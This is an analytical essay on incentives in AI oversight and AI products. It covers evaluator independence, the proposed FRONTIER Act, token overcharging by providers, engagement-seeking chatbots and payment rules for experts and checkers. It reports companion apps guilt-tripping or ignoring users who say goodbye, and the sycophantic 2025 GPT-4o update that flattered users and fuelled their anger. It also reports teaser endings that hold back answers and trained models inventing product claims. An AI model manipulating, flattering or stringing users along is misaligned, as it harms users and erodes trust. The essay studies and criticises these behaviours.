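Evaluators have written their own rules on independence. Transluce's *Governance* explains that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including owning shares in the developer or having staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Transluce, which helped to create the standard, will use the checklist to report on its pilot with OpenAI.

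In September 2026 more than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with stricter terms. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have no owners among the leading AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings. The payment condition would rule out bounties as well as bonuses for a good result. It would still allow a developer to choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee, so the evaluator could still hope for another contract.

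The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This could discourage leniency, because if one vendor missed an obvious problem, another might contradict it. It would work less well if each vendor examined a different subject, as in OpenAI's trial, where the four tasks only partly overlap.

Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that these organisations are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if charities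 linked to BP and Shell funded the organisations that inspected oil companies.

Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the connections exist, but not how they affect findings. A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Both could influence the same evaluator. Bak-Coleman says his point concerns the structure and the public's trust in it as well as actual influence. Borrowing a test from METR's own policy, he asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

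People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman by directing him to AEF-1. He answered with a second post about gaps in the standard, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The forum is not known to have replied publicly, but the post appeared only on December 3.

The checklist's clearest gap is in employment, because it covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" and so misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. Bak-Coleman found that one person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, although the answer on the checklist was no. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have revealed the fact anyway. Scientific journals often ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

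This criticism is convincing because a job offer can matter more to an individual than the next contract matters to the vendor. Suppose an evaluator earns $150,000 and the developer under review is considering offering them a job at $600,000. If a harsh finding reduced the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator an expected $45,000 in the first year. This would be true even if the evaluator's employer refused to take money from the developer. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in the protocols for its trial, which may partly address this problem.

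Another gap concerns control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it does, the risk is that Goodfire would be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, since a harsh report could benefit Anthropic.

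He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure created by evaluators' desire for future access. This is the hardest problem for a code written by evaluators. They can refuse a payment or disclose a job offer, but they cannot make a developer invite them back after a bad report, whereas a law could.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require the largest American AI developers to undergo two kinds of outside review. One is a compliance audit, which would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. In the other, an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses, would assess whether that framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

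| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who selects | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer may pay | No clause; presumably the developer |
| Payment tied to results | Forbidden | Left to future rules on conflicts of interest |
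| Who can dismiss | No clause | No clause, though the government can revoke the licence |
| Frequency | Yearly | The IVO decides, but at least every six months |

The bill therefore leaves the central feature of client-paid review in place, because nothing in its section on IVOs prevents a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more agreeable one. Few companies would meet the higher thresholds, so an IVO might have only one or two clients and depend heavily on each. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and check that every IVO is independent of the AI industry. Those rules could restrict a developer's ability to dismiss its IVO, but the bill does not require them to.

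Other provisions make leniency riskier. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not officially see it first. The government could order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, much as technicians repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. But the developer might hire the second assessor. An IVO would also have to report within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

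The rules on losing a licence could lead IVOs to report too many weaknesses. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO can avoid this by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. An IVO is therefore safer if it lists every weakness it can think of, with a remedy for each. A developer would dislike such a list and might look for another IVO, so the effect depends on whether the IVO fears losing its licence more than losing the client.

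Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on IVOs. The bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would not have to pay the victims.

An IVO decides how often it reports, so if it is paid per report, it can increase its own income by reporting more often, much as a mechanic who both diagnoses and repairs can recommend more repairs. At $500,000 per report, for example, monthly reports would bring in $6 million a year and half-yearly reports $1 million. The bill requires the IVO to base the frequency on the risks, and future regulations could limit it further. A flat yearly fee would remove the incentive to report too often but, like any fixed fee, would reward doing the minimum.

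The bill seems designed with some of these problems in mind. It would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on the IVO market, including anything that threatens IVOs' independence. These reports would provide evidence that is currently missing, but only after the system had started.

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

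### State laws and the White House accord

Connecticut has gone further than Congress, but on a smaller scale. A law that Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 14, 2026, creates a pilot programme for independent verification. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields, so it has produced no results yet.

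Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, called Connecticut the first state to authorise such a pilot. In Fathom's statement, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes a model in which companies "opt for the benefits of being verified". If verification is optional and companies can choose among five organisations, each organisation has a reason to be the least demanding. The state could counter this by assigning verifiers or removing those whose approvals prove unreliable. Fathom has also praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition may lower prices, but the dispute over credit ratings suggests that it will not necessarily make reviewers stricter when clients choose them.

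California considered a similar plan in 2025. Senate Bill 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from their products. The bill died in the state Senate. The legal protection would have made a certificate worth far more to a developer than its fee, which would have increased the pressure on certifiers to approve developers.

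The latest federal arrangement is an accord between the White House and large AI companies, which the White House released on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safeguards, with an independent committee of each company's board overseeing the findings. Desai correctly points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, though her company would benefit from the professional standards she recommends. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. They include Transluce's unpaid review, which will lead to a public report, and Goodfire's work, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers.

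## Do assistants that earn by engagement leave users' questions open?

Unlike an evaluation vendor, a chat assistant serves the public on standard terms. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising that supports a free version, consumer subscriptions, business products, and usage fees from developers who build on the company's models.

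Each source of income gives the operator a different reason to want a longer conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reply costs 1 cent to produce. If advertisers pay 2 cents for each message a free user sends, the operator gains a cent every time the user writes again. A developer who pays by the token might pay 3 cents for a reply and 6 cents for one twice as long, so the operator gains from length even if the user never returns. A subscriber pays $20 a month however many messages they send, so 100 extra messages cost the operator a dollar, which it recovers only if they make the subscriber more likely to renew. If another month is worth $15 after costs, the chance of renewal has to rise by about 7 percentage points to cover that dollar.

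The ideal subscriber for an operator therefore sends few messages and keeps renewing. The operator can encourage renewal by solving users' problems quickly, but also by making them feel attached to the assistant.

Advertising, which began in February 2026, is ChatGPT's newest source of income and is growing fast. By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using it, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that sales were running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The higher rate is based on sales during a shopping peak. Even if it held for a full year, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion OpenAI expects to earn in 2026.

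Advertising may reward a hasty decision as much as a delayed one. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that infers what a user wants over several turns and then auctions the sponsored placement. A longer conversation could be more valuable if the user explains more of what they want, but an advertiser also gains when the user stops comparing products and buys one.

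### Billing by the token

OpenAI and Google both charge developers a fixed price per token. Under this pricing, a provider can overcharge for an answer by reporting more tokens than the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, by Velasco and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked about the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much.

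A provider that inflates its token counts can also look cheaper than an honest rival. If it halves its price per token but bills for twice as many tokens, it charges the same total as the rival, but customers who compare only advertised prices will choose the inflating provider.

One possible safeguard against overcharging is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, since a strange way of splitting a word would then stand out. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means no known method can find it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that splits some tokens and checks whether the result would pass as plausible. With a small Llama model set to produce unusually varied text, the procedure raised the token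 count by up to 11.2 percent under the loosest of three plausibility tests and 0.28 percent under the strictest. The experiment shows that such overcharging can be profitable, but it doesn't show that any company does it.

Pricing each token at the sum of its characters' prices removes the provider's gain from misreporting altogether. At a quarter of a cent per character, "Damascus" costs 2 cents however the provider divides it. Under any other token prices, the provider can gain by misreporting, because every single character is also a token. If a token's letters cost more in total than the token itself, the provider gains by splitting it. If they cost less, the provider gains by merging the letters into one token when the model produced them singly. The proof assumes that a bill is the sum of the token prices and that the text stays the same.

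The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from one answer to the next. Velasco and colleagues suggest setting the price per character at the old price per token times the average number of tokens per character, which keeps the average profit margin the same.

Pricing by the character stops a provider from misreporting a given text, but the provider still earns more by writing a longer one. A 400-word answer would still cost about twice as much as a 200-word one, so the secret lengthening that Chen and colleagues looked for in commercial services would remain profitable. The rule also gives users little protection when a provider bills for hidden reasoning, because they cannot count the characters.

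### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai earn money from conversation itself, through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations, and those who had written more were more likely to do so. An app can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

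The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a reason to stay, and some ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

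De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish differs from the other apps because it has a different purpose. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and users of some of the others had created the characters themselves and may have wanted drama. Chai also complicates the explanation, because its chatbots were the least manipulative of the five even though its developer had selected replies for engagement two years earlier.

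To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
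|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did not make them significantly more willing to quit. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra messages. In a third experiment, the promise worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a bond between user and chatbot. The needy and coercive replies also delayed people, who often stayed out of annoyance or politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they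 were leaving.

This is good evidence that an unanswered question can hold a user's attention, as the theory of gradual disclosure predicts. But the chatbot made up the question when participants wanted to leave; they had not asked it themselves. Withholding part of the answer to a user's tax question would be more harmful, and the experiments did not test that. They also measured how many minutes participants stayed, not whether they came back the next day.

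*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for general-purpose models, provides less evidence on this question. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts and used other models to check the replies for six kinds of manipulation, including user retention. The average rate for user retention was 77 percent, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. A reply counted if it tried to create a sense of friendship, but the prompts asked for friendship. In one of them, the user has had a rough day and "could really use a friend". A warm reply may be just what such a user wants, and since no real users took part, the benchmark cannot show whether warmth made anyone stay. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

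### Teaser endings

General assistants also keep offering users one more thing. *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (Newser, September 2025) summarised a test by Lila Shroff for the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT offered one headache remedy after another, each supposedly quicker than the last. ChatGPT should have given the last remedy first if it really was the best, and if all of them were equally good, the first answer was complete and the later offers served only to get the user to send another message.

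In early 2026 many users complained that ChatGPT's answers ended with clickbait-like teasers, and some suspected that training had taught the models to do this. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* argues that the cause was more likely the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before a conversation. It reports that several GPT-5 models, when asked how to rake a yard without a system prompt, produced no teasers in 450 attempts, although the same question often produced one on the ChatGPT website. None appeared in another 864 attempts with a random selection of questions and models from three companies. On the website, the teasers seemed to start in several models at once, and the author could no longer produce them on March 17, a day after they had last occurred.

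If a model produced teasers in even 1 percent of its answers to the yard question, the chance of seeing none in 450 attempts would be only about one in a hundred. The sudden start and end also fit a change of instructions better than a change in training. But the tests don't rule out that the models learned the habit in training and show it only when a system prompt is present. The tests also don't show why anyone would have written such an instruction, which could have been meant to increase engagement or to help users who don't know what to ask next.

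Some unwanted offers remained. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that GPT-5.6 keeps suggesting next steps even after being told to stop. One complaint cannot show how common this is, but it suggests testing whether offers are easy to turn off, as they should be if they help the user.

No known study has measured how often the information offered in a teaser should have been in the first answer. Researchers could accept the offer in every teaser across a large sample of conversations, then ask experts whether the first answer was already sufficient. This would distinguish withheld answers from optional extras, which counting teasers cannot do.

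### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

An assistant can also hold a user's attention through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

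The company's explanation concerns users' approval more than the time they spend. Training already rewarded the model for several things, such as correct and safe answers, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI thinks the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

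OpenAI considered engagement at a later stage, when it gave the update to a small number of users before the launch and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave to usage.

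Later reporting gave usage a larger role. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

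The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The harm was serious, but these cases don't show how much of it the chatbot caused or how many of them involved the April update. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes Hill's statement that OpenAI had since made the chatbot safer, with "less usage" as a result. If so, some of the earlier usage had depended on the behaviour the company removed.

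Sycophancy leaves fewer questions open, at least in the user's mind. Someone who asks whether a business plan makes sense and hears that it is brilliant has an answer, and may stop looking for a better one. The question has closed too early, but the conversation can still go on for hours because a delighted user has more to say. Measuring conversation length would therefore group this user with one who is still waiting for an answer, although the two need opposite remedies.

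### Models that train on an audience's choices

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pleasing an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) isolated that effect in a controlled setting. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote two versions of a sales pitch for every product, an election statement for every candidate and a social media post for every news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. One method trained the models on the winning versions, and a second also trained them on the audience's reasons.

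After training with the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5 percent of the time. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, which the paper reports as a 188.6 percent increase. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. El and Zou measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, and nine of the ten measurements got worse. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2 percent of the time.

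In one example, the product description for a protective watch case did not mention the material, and neither did the untrained model. After training, the model wrote that the case was soft silicone, so a customer who wondered about the material would get a made-up answer.

The link between popularity and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, winning 50.5 percent of comparisons, but the share that misrepresented products rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. Further training of any kind may have made the model less accurate. Training a third group of models on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the effect came from the audience. The models also wrote single messages, so they could not hold back part of an answer for later.

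### Engagement and conflict between people

Pursuing engagement can also prolong disputes between people, though the best evidence comes from social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared two versions of Twitter users' feeds by asking the users to rate posts from each. One version used the platform's own ranking, which favoured posts the user was likely to engage with, and the other showed the newest posts from accounts the user followed.

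The engagement ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts it chose for them, so their clicks were a poor guide to what they wanted. Ranking posts instead by what users said they valued reduced anger and hostility, but may also have reduced exposure to opposing views.

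These results concern a feed that selects from other people's public posts. A chat assistant writes its own replies to one person in private, so it cannot start a public argument by choosing whose post to show. It could still make a private quarrel worse by telling each side they are right. This is a reasonable concern because OpenAI admitted that the GPT-4o update fuelled anger, but no known experiment has tested it by following both sides of a dispute.

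### When a user comes back

One defence of engagement measures is that people return to an assistant because it helps them, as patients return to a good doctor. The Chai trials from 2023 offer some support. Besides rewarding replies that kept a conversation going, Irvine and colleagues tried rewarding replies that users did not ask the chatbot to rewrite, since such a request usually means that the user disliked the reply. They compared each version with the same chatbot without any reward, and measured retention on the thirtieth day.

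| Reply selected because the user was likely to | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply without a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that users accepted hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as selecting replies that kept users talking. Each retention figure has a margin of error of around 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The conversations were also all casual. Still, a company that cares about renewals may do better by improving its replies than by prolonging conversations.

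*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, those with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them, while the most frequent visitors had shorter ones. The data cannot show that long sessions drove people away. But if they do, an operator that sells advertising by the message and one that sells subscriptions would want different conversations from the same user.

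Retention is a better measure than length, but it also rose for the wrong reasons in the GPT-4o episode, because people came back to a model that flattered them. Users may also come back because the last answer did not work. Suppose two assistants each receive 20 messages a week from a typical user, and the first settles eight questions a week while the second settles two. Their usage figures are identical, and so is their advertising income if advertisers pay by the message.

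To tell them apart, an operator or an outside researcher would need to know what happened to each question.

| What to measure | If answers are useful | If the assistant holds answers back |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the next visit | A new question | The same question again |
| Expert review of the first reply | It contains what the user needed | A later reply supplies a missing step |
| Effect of removing teaser endings for randomly chosen users | They settle fewer questions | They settle as many with fewer messages |
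| User's situation a week later | The problem is solved | The problem remains, or someone else solved it |

The random trial would provide the best evidence, because hard questions take many messages and bring users back even when the assistant answers as well as it can. A similar trial could give all users the same model, show advertisements to only some of them, and test whether those users need more messages to settle comparable questions. Companies that already test updates on small groups of users could run both trials. They would have to judge the answers independently of users' ratings, since a flattered user may report that a problem is solved when it is not.

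## Which payment rules reward settling a question correctly?

Paying for settled questions instead of hours or messages is difficult because people usually hire an expert to answer a question they cannot answer themselves. A good payment rule has to reward a correct answer even when the payer would not recognise one.

### Flat fees and settlement bonuses

An expert on a flat fee earns nothing extra by prolonging a case, and the payer only needs to know that the case has ended. But each extra hour of work lowers what the expert earns per hour, so the fee rewards closing cases too early.

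Criminal defence in the United States provides some evidence. About 80 percent of people accused of crimes there cannot afford a lawyer, and many get one who works on a flat-fee contract. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes an example contract that pays $200 for a guilty plea and $500 for a trial. If the plea takes 2 hours and the trial 40, the lawyer earns $100 an hour for the plea and $12.50 an hour for the trial.

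In 2017 North Carolina made six counties pay court-appointed lawyers a flat fee per case, while the others kept paying by the hour (Lee 2021, *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*). *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense* compares how case outcomes changed in the two groups. Under flat fees, defendants were 11 percent more likely to be convicted and 37 percent more likely to go to jail or prison. The comparison is fairly convincing because the state picked the six counties arbitrarily. But lawyers could also have put in less effort because the fee was too low, not because it was flat, and more convictions do not prove that more verdicts were wrong.

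South Carolina also moved its appointed lawyers from hourly to flat fees. Schwall (2017) found that they then reported 48 percent fewer hours, though some of the earlier hours may have been padding, since lawyers had been paid for each hour they reported. In Schwall's model, a lawyer on a flat fee will accept a plea with a longer sentence for the client, but this effect can be offset if the lawyer's chance of getting future cases depends on effort in the current one. When Schwall tested the model on a flat fee with this incentive, there was no statistically significant difference in sentences from those under hourly pay. A flat fee may therefore do less harm when whoever assigns cases can see how well the lawyer handled the last one.

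A settlement bonus has the same weakness if any answer earns it. Suppose an expert is 70 percent sure of an answer and could be 95 percent sure after another round of work that costs 20. With a bonus of 100, answering now earns 100 and working first earns 80 after costs. If the expert has to return the bonus for a wrong answer, and every wrong answer is discovered, answering now earns an average of 70 and working first earns 75. If only half of the wrong answers are discovered, the averages are 85 and 77.5, so answering now pays more again.

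In this example, the repayment rule works only if more than 80 percent of wrong answers are discovered. Doubling the bonus lowers that figure to 40 percent, so a payer can make up for weak checking with a larger bonus. But a payer who never finds out which answers were wrong cannot use the rule.

### Equal margins

Experts who diagnose a problem and also sell the remedy can profit from a wrong diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show how prices can remove this incentive. In their model, a small repair fixes only small problems, a large repair fixes both small and large ones, and only the expert knows which problem the customer has.

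Suppose a small repair costs a garage 50 and a large one costs it 200. If the garage charges 80 and 260, it makes 30 on the small repair and 60 on the large one, so it always recommends the large one. If it charges 80 and 210, it makes only 10 on the large repair, so it always recommends the small one, even when the small repair will not fix the car. If it charges 80 and 230, it makes 30 on either repair and has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

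The garage also has a reason to choose prices with equal margins. Customers who know its costs can work out from the price list which repair it will recommend, and they will pay less if they expect the wrong one. Suppose a working car is worth 300 to each customer, a diagnosis costs the customer 10, and one customer in four has a large problem. A garage without competitors can make an average of 202.50 per customer with equal margins. It can make at most 165 with prices that lead it to do only small repairs, and 90 with prices that lead it to do only large ones. With competition, the margins are still equal but fall to zero.

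The result depends on several assumptions:

- Customers all value the repair equally and are equally likely to have a large problem.
- A customer who has had the diagnosis goes through with the repair at the same garage.
- The customer can verify which repair the garage did, so it cannot bill for one it did not do.
- Customers know what each repair costs the garage.
- The garage can serve any number of customers.
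- An expert with no financial reason to prefer either repair does the right one.

Some of these conditions are hard to satisfy. In the example, the garage without competitors would charge 252.50 and 402.50, but nobody who was free to leave after the diagnosis would pay 402.50 to fix a car worth 300.

Limited capacity also changes which prices are neutral. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all jobs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer read as possible evidence of equal margins. But an hourly rate is neutral only when other customers are waiting. If the mechanics would otherwise be idle, a five-hour repair is more profitable for the garage than a one-hour repair.

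When customers do not know the expert's costs, they cannot tell whether the margins are equal. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang model an expert whose cost of fixing a major problem may be high or low. In their model, the expert sometimes gives a minor problem the major treatment, even though the customer can verify the treatment and the expert is liable for the outcome.

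Making treatment verifiable helped little in the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues set up, although theory predicts that this alone is enough to make the market efficient. In such experiments, sellers who earned the same margin on every treatment often still overtreated. Equal margins give sellers no financial reason to prefer either honesty or cheating, so even a weak motive of another kind can decide what they do.

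An evaluation vendor could apply the rule by selling follow-up studies at cost. In the earlier example, where the vendor gains most from an inconclusive report, that report would then be worth no more to the vendor than a reassuring one. A damaging report would still be worth less than either, because it makes the next contract less likely. Equal margins can therefore discourage a vendor from leaving questions open, but the vendor would still have a reason to be lenient.

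### The verifier's dilemma

A payer who cannot judge an answer may hire someone else to check it, but then has to make sure that the checker really checks. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, study this problem in blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. Some of the computers earn money by checking the work of others. The difficulty, known since 2015 as the verifier's dilemma, follows in a few steps:

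1. Suppose all workers are honest and all checkers check.
2. Every check then ends in the same report, "pass".
3. A checker who reports "pass" without looking gets the same pay and saves the cost of the check, so checkers stop checking.
4. Once nobody checks, a worker can save effort by cheating and will not be caught, so workers start to cheat.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if a report can only be "pass" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something, then no system of payments can give workers a reason always to be honest and checkers a reason always to check. When all workers are honest, checkers can report "pass" without checking, which weakens the workers' reason to be honest.

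Paying checkers for each fault they find does not solve the problem. If a check costs 10 and 1 item in 1,000 is faulty, a checker needs a reward of 10,000 per fault to break even. If workers then become more careful and only 1 item in 2,000 is faulty, a check earns an average of 5, and checkers stop checking. Cheating becomes safer and spreads until about 1 item in 1,000 is faulty again. A reward of 20,000 would halve that rate, but no finite reward would bring it to zero.

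A checker paid only per error earns nothing once the work is free of errors, so their income depends on errors continuing, even if they sincerely want there to be none.

The dilemma matters less when checking takes little work. Checking a block of Bitcoin transactions takes so little computation that participants may do it even without a reward. But checking that someone trained an AI model as promised can mean repeating part of the training, which takes a lot of computation.

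### Planted errors

A checker's income need not depend on real faults if the payer secretly plants errors and rewards the checker for finding those too. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and 0.1 percent a real one, a checker finds something in 5.1 percent of checks. When each check costs 10, the reward per fault must then be at least 10 / 0.051, or about 196. A reward of 200 covers the cost of checking even if no real faults are left.

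Planting errors makes the checker's income much steadier at about the same average cost, since 51 rewards of 196 cost about as much as one of 10,000. Someone who checks 100 items has a 90 percent chance of earning nothing if only real faults count, but about a 0.5 percent chance if planted errors count too.

Truebit, a system by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner for running a blockchain's large calculations on outside computers, is an early version of the idea. It occasionally forces the computer doing the work to submit a wrong answer, and whoever reports the error wins a prize. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses planted errors in a scheme for verifying AI training. Checkers repeat a few randomly chosen stages of the training, which will not catch every cheat but can make cheating unprofitable. If a checker repeats 3 of 100 stages, a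 trainer who faked one stage has a 3 percent chance of being caught, and one who faked half of them has an 88 percent chance.

Someone trustworthy has to make planted errors, keep them secret and remove them afterwards. The errors also have to resemble real faults, because a checker who learns to recognise them will look for nothing else. Even a checker who finds every planted error may miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. If an AI developer tests an evaluation vendor's diligence by giving it a model with a hidden flaw, someone independent of both should choose the flaw, because the developer could pick an easy one and then praise the vendor's thoroughness.

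Payment is still per finding, so it also encourages false reports. The payer can discourage these by including items known to be sound and fining anyone who reports a fault in them. In the Gujarat experiment, the technicians' repeat measurements gave the payer a similar independent standard without planted items.

### Peer prediction

Often nobody knows the right answer to the items being checked. Peer prediction, a method from 2005, can still be used in these cases because it pays checkers based on how their reports on the same item compare. Teachers can use it when students grade one another's work. Market scoring rules, by contrast, work only if the correct answer later becomes known.

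Paying for agreement alone would fail, because checkers who always report "pass" always agree. Agreement on an unusual report has to be worth more. The following payments to one of two checkers illustrate this:

| This checker's report | The other reports "pass" | The other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | 0 | 0 |
| "Fault" | −20 | 300 |

Suppose 5 percent of items are faulty, a check costs 10 and never misses a fault, and the other checker is honest. An honest checker earns an average of 5 per item (0.05 × 300 − 10). Always reporting "pass" without looking earns nothing, and always reporting "fault" loses an average of 4. The payments in *It Takes Two* meet stricter conditions but also make honesty the best choice when the other checkers are honest.

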